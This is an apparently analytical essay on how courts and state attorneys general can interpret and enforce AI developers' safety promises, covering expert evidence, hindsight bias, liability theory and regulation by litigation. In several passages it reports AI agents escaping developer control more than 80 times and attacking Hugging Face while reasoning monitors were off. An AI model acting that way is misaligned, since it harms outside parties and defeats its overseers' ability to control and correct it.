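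Courts have occasionally closed something down before it hurt anyone. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order that closed a chemical-waste landfill and made its owner dig up the waste, although the site had permits and the expected disaster had not happened. The landfill sat above an abandoned coal mine, and experts testified that the ground would sink and let the chemicals escape. The trial took 104 days and the litigation four years. The experts could describe step by step how a mine subsides. Nobody can yet describe a loss of control over AI nearly as confidently, so *Wilsonville* helps the advocacy groups much less than it helps California, which can point to more than 80 past incidents.

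An injunction or abatement order governs future conduct, whatever prompted the case. A judge can also have a monitor check compliance as the technology changes. In the government's antitrust case against Microsoft, a 2002 judgment set up a committee of three software experts with access to the company's staff and source code, and the committee stayed in place until 2011. A similar committee could oversee an AI developer through many generations of models, provided the order it enforced was more specific than the FTC order overturned in LabMD.

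### How a judge learns about the technology

Judges learn most of what they know about the AI in a case from the two sides. When xAI challenged California's training-data law, the judge criticized the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about how developers build models, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI builds models itself and could presumably have supplied the details. The judge didn't have to find them, and counted their absence against the company.

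Each side usually hires experts. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a federal judge must decide whether an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the testimony. The judge considers whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, what standards govern it and whether the field accepts it. Florida's courts adopted this approach in 2019. California's courts use their own test, though judges there also exclude speculative testimony.

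An expert testifying on whether Astra's 91.5% refusal rate was "sufficient" would have trouble answering several of these questions. Someone could repeat the test, but its error rate depends on how well it predicts attacks that nobody has invented yet, and there is no accepted standard for what score is enough. If the judge excluded both sides' experts for this reason, the side with the burden of proof would lose, which in most of these cases is the side accusing the developer. *Daubert* also doesn't address experts' partisanship, and many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the developers, used to work for them, or own shares in them.

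Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets a judge appoint a neutral expert, whom both sides can question, but few judges do. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal trial judges for the Federal Judicial Center in the early 1990s and found that only about a fifth had ever appointed one, many of them just once. Judges said that few cases needed one and that they preferred to leave the evidence to the parties. The outcome almost always agreed with the appointed expert's advice, which is a reason for caution because the expert may in effect decide the case. Using appointed experts can also be slow. In 1996 a federal judge appointed four scientists to assess whether silicone breast implants caused disease, and they reported two years later.

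A judge can also hand part of a case to a special master, often a lawyer or academic with relevant knowledge. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 53 limits what a master can do, and an earlier Microsoft dispute shows where the limit lies. In a settlement approved in 1995, Microsoft agreed not to require computer makers to take other products as a condition of licensing Windows, but it remained free to develop "integrated products". In 1997 the government argued that bundling the Internet Explorer browser with Windows 95 broke the agreement. The trial judge appointed Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, to study the facts and propose an answer.

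The federal appeals court in Washington removed Lessig in June 1998 because interpreting the settlement was the judge's own job, and complexity did not justify giving that job to someone else. The court also read "integrated products" broadly, in Microsoft's favor, partly because it doubted that judges were competent to second-guess software design. Microsoft put Windows 98 on sale two days later. A court asked to interpret "sufficiently minimize" might defer to OpenAI for the same reason, so a developer could benefit from writing a promise too technical for a judge to apply.

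Many disputes over safety promises don't require much technical expertise. A judge can determine whether anyone was monitoring an experiment at a particular time without knowing how a language model works. Expertise matters most when a company has promised that something, such as its monitoring, is good enough.

### What discovery can reach

Courts can demand documents and testimony, which gives them an advantage over better-informed outsiders. Musk's lawsuit brought out Greg Brockman's journal and Zico Kolter's testimony about delayed models, neither of which an evaluator could have found online.

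California's investigation is a harder test because, according to Attorney General Bonta, OpenAI refused to provide "detailed information about the full universe of incidents known to the company". Yet Bonta says OpenAI also admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, about three times the number it had disclosed publicly. The investigation therefore turned up an important fact within weeks, even though Bonta describes it as thwarted. He will probably need discovery to learn how serious most of the incidents were.

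Discovery can't recover records that never existed. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on the evaluations involved in the July attack, so some of the agents' reasoning may be lost. The lack of monitoring is still good evidence against a claim of constant oversight. The public also may not see what California obtains, because judges routinely let companies keep trade secrets and security details confidential during a case, and most of the file may stay confidential if the parties settle.

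### Judging precautions after an accident

A judge who does get the full record will read it knowing the outcome. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how much this matters. They asked people to consider whether a city should pay an operator to watch a drawbridge during the winter, to keep debris from building up and causing a flood. One group read the evidence as if at a hearing before the city decided. A second group read matching evidence as if at a trial, after the city had declined to hire anyone and a flood had damaged a nearby property. The researchers told both groups that the precaution was justified if the chance of a flood in a year was more than 10%.

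In the first group, 24% thought the city should take the precaution. In the second, 57% found the city negligent for not taking it, and the group also gave higher estimates of the flood's likelihood. A third group received the same trial materials as the second, plus a judge's instruction that warned them about hindsight and asked them to consider other ways events could have turned out. Their answers did not differ significantly from the second group's.

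The participants were not real jurors and did not deliberate, but professional judges seem to have the same weakness. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave 167 federal magistrate judges the facts of a case and asked which outcome on appeal had been most likely. Judges who had been told that a particular outcome had occurred were much more likely to pick it. This matters for California's deception claim, which a judge will decide without a jury.

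It is fairer to interpret "robust monitoring" as a reader would have in June than to decide, after the attack on Hugging Face, that it meant monitoring that would have caught those agents. Evidence from before the accident is the best protection against hindsight. In this case, OpenAI staff reportedly connected suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation in late June and let it continue. The judge in SolarWinds dismissed claims that he thought relied on hindsight.

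The experiment doesn't establish that the first group was right about the flood. People may underestimate a kind of disaster they have never seen, which may explain some of the gap. If so, judging AI precautions only by what seemed reasonable beforehand would be too lenient on developers.

### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

Any system that assigns blame only after harm occurs has problems with slowness, ignorance and hindsight. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1984), compares that approach with safety rules set in advance. It identifies four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether that party might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

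The middle two weaken a company's reasons to be careful. In a simplified model, let x be what the company spends on precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident, and h the harm an accident would cause. Society does best when x + p(x)·h is as small as possible. But if the company has only a chance q of being held liable and can pay no more than w, which is less than h, it will try to minimize x + q·p(x)·w.

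Suppose an AI accident would do $500 billion of harm, the developer could pay at most $50 billion, and it has a 50% chance of being held liable. A safeguard that cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point is worth $5 billion to society (1% of $500 billion) but saves the developer only $250 million in expected damages (1% of half of $50 billion). A developer that cared only about money would therefore refuse to spend $1 billion on the safeguard.

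This part of the theory fits frontier developers well, and it favors regulation for two reasons. First, developers might be unable to pay for the harm they cause. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint cites Anthropic's warning that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Second, developers might escape liability. Hugging Face could trace its attackers, but proving that a particular model had helped someone design a pathogen would be much harder, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no working court to sue in.

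A company usually understands its own risks better than an official does, which favors liability over regulation. AI developers know more about their models than any agency, but they also say they don't fully understand them. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.3-Codex without being able to establish whether it had a dangerous ability. A regulator that saw test results from every developer might also notice a pattern that no single company could. Developers' knowledge therefore still favors liability, but less than a trucking company's would.

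Liability also tends to cost less to run than regulation, because courts do nothing until someone is hurt, while inspectors have to be paid every year. The saving is large when the system covers millions of drivers but small when it covers perhaps a dozen frontier developers, and ten states are already paying for separate lawsuits about one company's chatbot. OpenAI itself has asked for rules that cover the whole industry, "not just one company", in its response to Florida's motion.

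In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) showed that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. A regulator that can't tell risky companies from safe ones has to set one standard for all of them, which will be too lax for the riskier ones. Liability gives those companies a reason to do more than the standard requires.

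His comparison applies only loosely to suits over safety promises, because he was writing about companies that pay for the harm they cause. An attorney general can seek penalties for a false assurance before any accident, when the company can pay them without going bankrupt. But the penalty depends on what the company said and how many violations the judge counts, and it may have little relation to how dangerous the model was.

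California's SB 53 combines the two approaches by requiring large developers to follow a safety standard but letting each of them write its own. The state benefits from the developer's knowledge without having to match it. But a company that could never pay for the worst accidents has less reason than the public does to set the standard high.

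## How much authority the resulting readings have

SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety standard. Unless a court interprets that standard, the developer also decides what it means. OpenAI interpreted the disputed line in its *Preparedness Framework* itself, and its reading may have been right, but it had a stake in the answer.

### The case for a judge's reading

A judge has no stake in whether OpenAI kept its promise, must hear both sides, can force the company to produce its records, and usually has to explain the decision in public. If the judge gets it wrong, the loser can appeal. Nobody else who interprets these promises works under all of these conditions. The Midas Project gave its reasons publicly but could not make OpenAI hand over anything. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can see the records, but its members are OpenAI's own leaders.

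In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that the guarantee of a hearing is what defines a court. He pointed out that we condemn a judge who sleeps through a lawyer's argument, but not a voter who sleeps through a campaign broadcast. The parties to a lawsuit can influence the result only through evidence and argument, so the hearing would be meaningless if the judge did not even claim to decide rationally. We expect less justification from a farmer who trades potatoes for onions, who need only say that the trade suited both sides.

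A court can also act usefully without fully understanding the technology. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes how the Wisconsin Supreme Court handled COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its method was a trade secret, so the judges could not check it. They still allowed trial courts to consider its scores, but required written warnings about its limits and did not let the scores determine a sentence. Similarly, a judge who couldn't assess the quality of OpenAI's monitoring could still stop the company from calling it "constant".

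### Whether developers now face a forum

Rost's main complaint about voluntary safety commitments is that nobody can make a developer defend its decisions: "No forum exists before which labs must justify safety decisions." The paper, published in April 2026, takes its test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Outsiders must be able to find out what the company did, and a competent body must be able to demand a justification and impose consequences. Rost rates the voluntary commitments as "failing" on all three and federal regulation of medical devices as "strong", but acknowledges that another analyst could reasonably disagree on borderline ratings.

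The claim was already slightly too strong in April, because California's attorney general could sue a developer under SB 53 for breaking its own framework, though he had not done so. Enforcers have since begun using their existing powers. In June, 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and New York had subpoenaed records on subjects including minors and internal policies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026). In August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) ordered OpenAI to appear in an investigation under the state's deceptive-practices law. The table applies Bovens's test to the situation in early December.

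| Condition | What the investigations and lawsuits have added | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Subpoenas, and OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times | Details of most of those incidents |
| Justification | Court rules that require OpenAI to respond to each complaint | A full response to any state's deception claims |
| Consequences | Courts that can order penalties and injunctions | A ruling on any of the promises |

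So a forum now exists, but OpenAI has not yet had to justify anything there. A court can act only after someone sues, and a deception claim covers a narrower question than the one Rost has in mind. When Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in May 2025, outside observers thought it had weakened several commitments. Under deception law, a court could decide whether Anthropic had misled anyone about the policy, but not whether the change was wise. California's nuisance claim and Florida's negligence claims come closer to Rost's question because they let a court consider whether OpenAI behaved reasonably.

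### Settlements, juries and conflicting rulings

Most of the advantages of a judge's reading disappear if the parties settle. The law professor Owen Fiss argued in *Against Settlement* (1984) that a court's job is to explain and enforce public values, which it cannot do when the parties settle. A settlement also may not change how the company behaves. Texas's roughly $1.4 billion privacy settlement with Google did not require the company to change its business practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* (2025).

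Even a trial may not produce public reasons for the decision. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October filed separately so that they could try their cases before local juries. The courts that Bernard and Hendrix list are in counties ranging from Maricopa County, Arizona, with more than four million residents, to Mason County, West Virginia, with about 25,000. A jury adds legitimacy because it lets ordinary people help decide how the public would understand a promise. But other developers could not learn from a bare verdict which words were the problem.

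The courts could also disagree without any of them making a mistake. Suppose Arizona, Florida and Kansas each challenged the sentence "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Arizona's courts have asked whether the "least sophisticated reader" would be misled, while Florida's ask about a consumer acting reasonably. Kansas would have to show that OpenAI knew or had reason to know the claim was false, if it sued under the part of its law that covers false claims about a product's characteristics. OpenAI could lose in Arizona because the least sophisticated reader would miss the hedge in "helps", and win in Florida because a reasonable consumer would notice it. Each state's highest court has the final say on that state's law, and the US Supreme Court can't reconcile the rulings unless a federal question is involved.

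Some states also rely on other laws: Arkansas on a statute protecting children's and teenagers' privacy, Montana on its general privacy law, and Iowa on a provision that increases penalties for harm to older people. These claims make it more likely that a state wins something without a ruling on whether OpenAI's safety statements were true. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* reports that British Columbia has sued too, so there may also be a Canadian reading.

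In practice, the strictest state might set the wording for the whole country, because OpenAI mostly publishes one version of each statement. A loss in one state could also hurt OpenAI in others. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that new plaintiffs in federal court can sometimes hold a defendant to a finding from an earlier case it lost. Many state courts allow this too, though Florida's generally require both cases to involve the same parties. A win would help OpenAI much less, because a state that took no part in the first case can usually still bring its own.

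However, this rule would not make one state's decision binding nationwide. The issue has to be the same in both cases, and a finding under Arizona law that OpenAI misled the least sophisticated reader does not establish that it misled a reasonable one. The Supreme Court also warned against relying on a finding when other judgments had favored the defendant. If OpenAI won in Iowa and lost in Idaho, a judge in Montana would probably decide the question independently.

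### Who chooses the cases

Critics call the states' approach regulation by litigation. The phrase became popular after 46 states settled with the largest tobacco companies in 1998 for more than $200 billion and restrictions on advertising that no legislature had passed. Robert Reich, President Clinton's former labor secretary, objected in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2000 that such lawsuits were "end runs around the democratic process". He agreed with many of the lawsuits' aims, but thought officials should have been persuading voters instead of making law in settlement talks.

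Some of the states' demands of OpenAI fit Reich's description. Texas wants a court-appointed evaluator to approve OpenAI's new models, which would amount to a licensing system for one company. In an August letter, the coalition led by the Iowa Attorney General told OpenAI to stop all tests of the kind that led to the Hugging Face attack until it could show it would run them "in a controlled and responsible way". That may well have been a sensible request, but no judge or legislature had decided what "responsible" required.

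Attorneys general also choose whom to sue, and in 43 states they are elected. OpenAI has drawn scrutiny from both parties, although all but one of the attorneys general who sued it in October were Republicans, as were all 15 who had signed the August letter. The investigation reported in June involved 42 attorneys general, more than either party has, so it must have included both, and Bonta is a Democrat. Gibson Dunn's *The Rise of the State Attorneys General* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, describes aggressive coalitions on both sides. Whatever their party, attorneys general with higher ambitions have more to gain from suing the maker of ChatGPT than from suing a developer that few voters have heard of.

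The states' use of private lawyers has drawn more criticism. Douglas Gansler, a former Maryland attorney general who now works at a corporate law firm, told Bloomberg Government that law firms "always shop cases to the AGs". In the Google settlement, Texas's outside firm stood to earn up to $371 million. Marc Zwillinger, who has defended technology companies against states, said that attorneys general should use a prosecutor's discretion in consumer cases and act in the interest of justice. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase accused Oregon's attorney general of "regulation-by-ambush" and sued for records of the office's dealings with plaintiffs' lawyers.

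Mike Hilgers, Nebraska's attorney general, defends hiring outside lawyers for contingent fees. He told Bloomberg Government that his consumer team has "six or seven lawyers" on a given day, and that small states use contingent fees because they don't want to risk taxpayers' money. Nebraska is one of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October, and a team that small probably couldn't take on a company of OpenAI's size alone. Outside lawyers are often uncontroversial when they supply expertise the office lacks, but controversial when they work for a share of the winnings on a politically charged case, according to a law school text on Open Casebook. Many critics make roughly the same distinction.

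The law professor Wendy Wagner offered a broader defense in *When All Else Fails* (2007), arguing that lawsuits can be better than regulators at getting information about dangerous products, because lawyers are motivated to dig for what companies would rather keep from an agency. The 80 incidents that OpenAI disclosed to California are a good example, although Bonta's office obtained that number through an investigation before it sued. Defenders can also reply to Reich that legislatures wrote the consumer-protection laws and can amend them if they dislike the results.

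California's Supreme Court has tried to keep private lawyers from controlling public cases. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), which arose from the lead-paint litigation, it allowed local governments to hire lawyers on contingent fees as long as government lawyers kept control of the case, including any settlement. Other states have their own rules.

The fees that the state's lawyers stand to earn are a better reason to distrust a settlement than a ruling. A judge who rules on "built with safety in mind" has no share in the award and can reject the state's reading, but nobody independent checks that reading in a settlement. The eight complaints also share counsel, so they are closer to one interpretation filed eight times than to eight interpretations that officials reached independently.

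### Whether a court should decide what is "adequate"

In its nuisance claim, California asks a court to decide which safeguards would have been adequate. Fuller's essay gives a reason to doubt that a court should do this.

Fuller thought courts were badly suited to what he called polycentric problems, in which each part of the answer affects all the others. He compared such problems to a spider web, where a pull on one strand changes the tension everywhere. One of his examples was a collection of paintings that a woman left to two museums "in equal shares". If one museum gets the Renoir, it may care less about the Cézanne and more about the Bellows, so the museums can't argue sensibly about one painting at a time.

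His railway example is closer to AI safety. A court holds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at a crossing where someone was hurt. If that crossing is like all the others on the line, the railway now has reason to build underpasses everywhere. But blasting and construction might kill more people than the crossings would. The court has decided a question about the whole line after hearing evidence about one accident.

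A judge could make the same mistake with OpenAI. Ordering the company to cut all its hacking tests off from the internet would make another attack like the one on Hugging Face less likely. But models might behave differently in a sealed environment, so OpenAI could learn less about what they would do after release. Requiring Astra to refuse more than 91.5% of harmful cyber requests might also make it refuse more requests from security engineers who use it to find and fix weaknesses. Those engineers, and the people their work protects, would not be parties to the case.

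Fuller's objection is much weaker against a deception claim. A judge can decide whether someone was watching an experiment on a particular night in July without balancing the interests of everyone who uses AI. Fuller said that almost every case has some polycentric elements and that the question is when they become too significant. By that test, a court is well suited to decide whether a company kept a promise of "constant oversight." A promise of "robust monitoring" is harder to judge, and "adequate safeguards" may be too hard unless the company or a regulator has already supplied a measure.

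He also suggested that courts can cope better if they are willing to revise precedents as new problems appear. For problems that were too polycentric, he thought the only suitable methods were management by someone in charge and agreement between the people involved. The FTC's consent orders are weak authority on what a promise meant, but if he was right, negotiation may be a better way than a trial to work out which safeguards a company should have. However, the public affected by those safeguards does not take part in the negotiation.

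Abram Chayes, another Harvard law professor, disputed Fuller's limits in *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976), observing that federal judges were already supervising the reform of schools and prisons, which involve just as many competing interests. Those judges often kept a case for years and adjusted their orders as they learned what worked. A California judge could supervise OpenAI this way, though the technology would change faster than prisons do.

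*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) examines the costs of a similar choice. Lawmakers can set a law's content in advance, which Kaplow calls a rule, or leave it to be decided when someone applies the law to past conduct, which he calls a standard. A rule might list the chemicals that a factory may not release into a river. A standard would forbid "hazardous" releases and leave a court to decide afterward which chemicals were hazardous. "Adequate safeguards" is plainly a standard. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to follow and apply.

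Counting only the costs of writing a rule and deciding disputes, a rule is cheaper than a standard if, before it becomes obsolete, it saves more on disputes than it cost to write. Suppose a rule costs $20 million to write and saves $4 million per dispute. It would need more than five disputes to be cheaper. With perhaps a dozen frontier developers and rapidly changing models, there might be only two or three disputes before someone had to rewrite the rule, so on this calculation it looks sensible to let courts decide what "adequate" means.

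But the calculation leaves out how companies behave before anyone sues. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can cheaply find out what it requires, which favors rules. A developer that must guess what a judge will call adequate in 2028 may guess too low. If that mistake could lead to a catastrophe, spending an extra $20 million on a rule would be worthwhile.

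Kaplow (1997) notes in *General Characteristics of Rules* that a vague law works almost like a rule if everyone knows a court will probably rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous. A published federal test of monitoring systems could make the meaning of "adequate" similarly predictable, provided judges made clear that they would give the test weight. A developer could also do this alone, and more cheaply, by publishing its threshold before running the test.

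### Fair notice

If nobody has settled what a promise means beforehand, a court has to decide after the company has acted. The US Supreme Court has sometimes found this unfair. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), it set aside the Federal Communications Commission's findings against two networks over brief swearing and nudity on television. The agency had tightened its policy in 2004 and then applied it to earlier broadcasts, when the networks could not have known about it.

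OpenAI would have a weaker complaint about promises it wrote itself. The complaint would be stronger if a court adopted a technical meaning nobody had suggested when the company wrote the promise, or if an enforcer had previously accepted the company's reading.

A judge can also decide what a promise means separately from how severely to punish its breach. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the judge must consider how willful the misconduct was when setting a penalty. The judge in Bonta's case could therefore read "robust monitoring" strictly and order OpenAI to stop using the phrase, but impose only a small penalty because the meaning had been uncertain. A developer that used the phrase after that ruling would have little basis for claiming the same uncertainty.

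Companies can seek guidance earlier by asking the FTC for an advisory opinion on something they plan to do. If the Commission itself approves and the business has disclosed all the relevant facts, the FTC will not act against it for relying on that advice in good faith, though it can withdraw the advice later. The Commission does not have to answer, and its opinion would not bind a state. Still, a developer that never asked would have weak grounds to complain that it wasn't told what its statement meant.

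### Whether lawsuits make companies promise less

A company can also avoid the problem by promising less. Pao and colleagues advise companies to search their public statements for words such as "all", "every" and "fully", which can turn a general message into a testable claim. They also recommend recording the factual basis for each claim before making it. Following only the first recommendation will lead a company to say less, while the second may help it discover that a claim is false and fix the problem.

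Privacy policies offer some evidence. Solove and Hartzog thought they had become vaguer over time, but companies were also collecting more data and using it in more ways, which makes a policy harder to write precisely. In *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation* (2016), Joel Reidenberg and colleagues scored privacy policies for vague words such as "may" and "generally". They found that policies companies had written freely were vaguer than bank notices that followed a form designed by federal regulators. This suggests that the law can make promises clearer by specifying what companies must say.

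Environmental claims provide better evidence that companies withdraw promises for legal reasons. In June 2024, Canada amended its Competition Act to require companies to have proper support for claims about environmental benefits. The Pathways Alliance, a group of six oil-sands companies, removed almost everything from its website and said the law had created uncertainty about what it could say. In 2025 the Royal Bank of Canada dropped a target of C$500 billion in sustainable finance, citing the same law. The bank had also reviewed its method and concluded that it might not have measured some of that finance appropriately, so the target may have been of little value to the public.

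Other silence is harder to explain. South Pole, a climate consultancy, surveyed more than 1,200 companies in 2022 and found that roughly one in four did not plan to publicize their science-based climate targets. Some may have feared lawsuits over exaggerated claims, and others may have feared criticism from activists or from politicians who oppose climate targets.

The table compares the two Canadian cases with recent changes to AI safety frameworks.

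| Change | Main reason given | Is fear of liability documented? |
|---|---|---|
| Pathways Alliance empties its website, June 2024 | Uncertainty created by the new Canadian law | Yes |
| Royal Bank of Canada drops its finance target, 2025 | The same law, and doubts about its measurements | Yes, along with another cause |
| OpenAI lets itself relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, April 2025 | Competition | No |
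| Anthropic drops its promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fall behind, February 2026 | Competition | No |
| OpenAI publishes a separate framework for legal compliance, May 2026 | New legal duties | Only for separating the documents |

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Rost likewise argues that when one developer weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. No frontier developer appears to have said that it weakened a framework to avoid being sued, but this is not strong evidence that none did, because a lawyer who recommended such a change would probably also recommend not explaining it. But OpenAI and Anthropic made two of the most important changes before any state had sued over a safety promise, and competition explains those changes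 well enough.

Anthropic and OpenAI now separate their compliance documents from their fuller voluntary ones, which is the clearest sign of legal caution. Each company still publishes both, so readers still have the information, but an attorney general may no longer be able to enforce the fuller document as a legal duty.

Laws that require publication limit how much a company can cut back its public safety statements. A large developer can't respond to a lawsuit by emptying its website, as the Pathways Alliance did, or by withholding its main safety document, as Nike did with its corporate responsibility report. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers to publish a report when they release a model. They will also have to publish a framework, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days, so a company that wants to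 promise less will have to do so publicly.

These laws do much less to stop a company from publishing a vague framework. Following the example of the bank notices, the state could specify some of the contents. It could require every framework to name the test for each dangerous ability, the score that triggers safeguards, and the score those safeguards must reach. A developer could still choose easy numbers, but its customers and competitors would see them, and a judge would not have to guess what "sufficient" meant.
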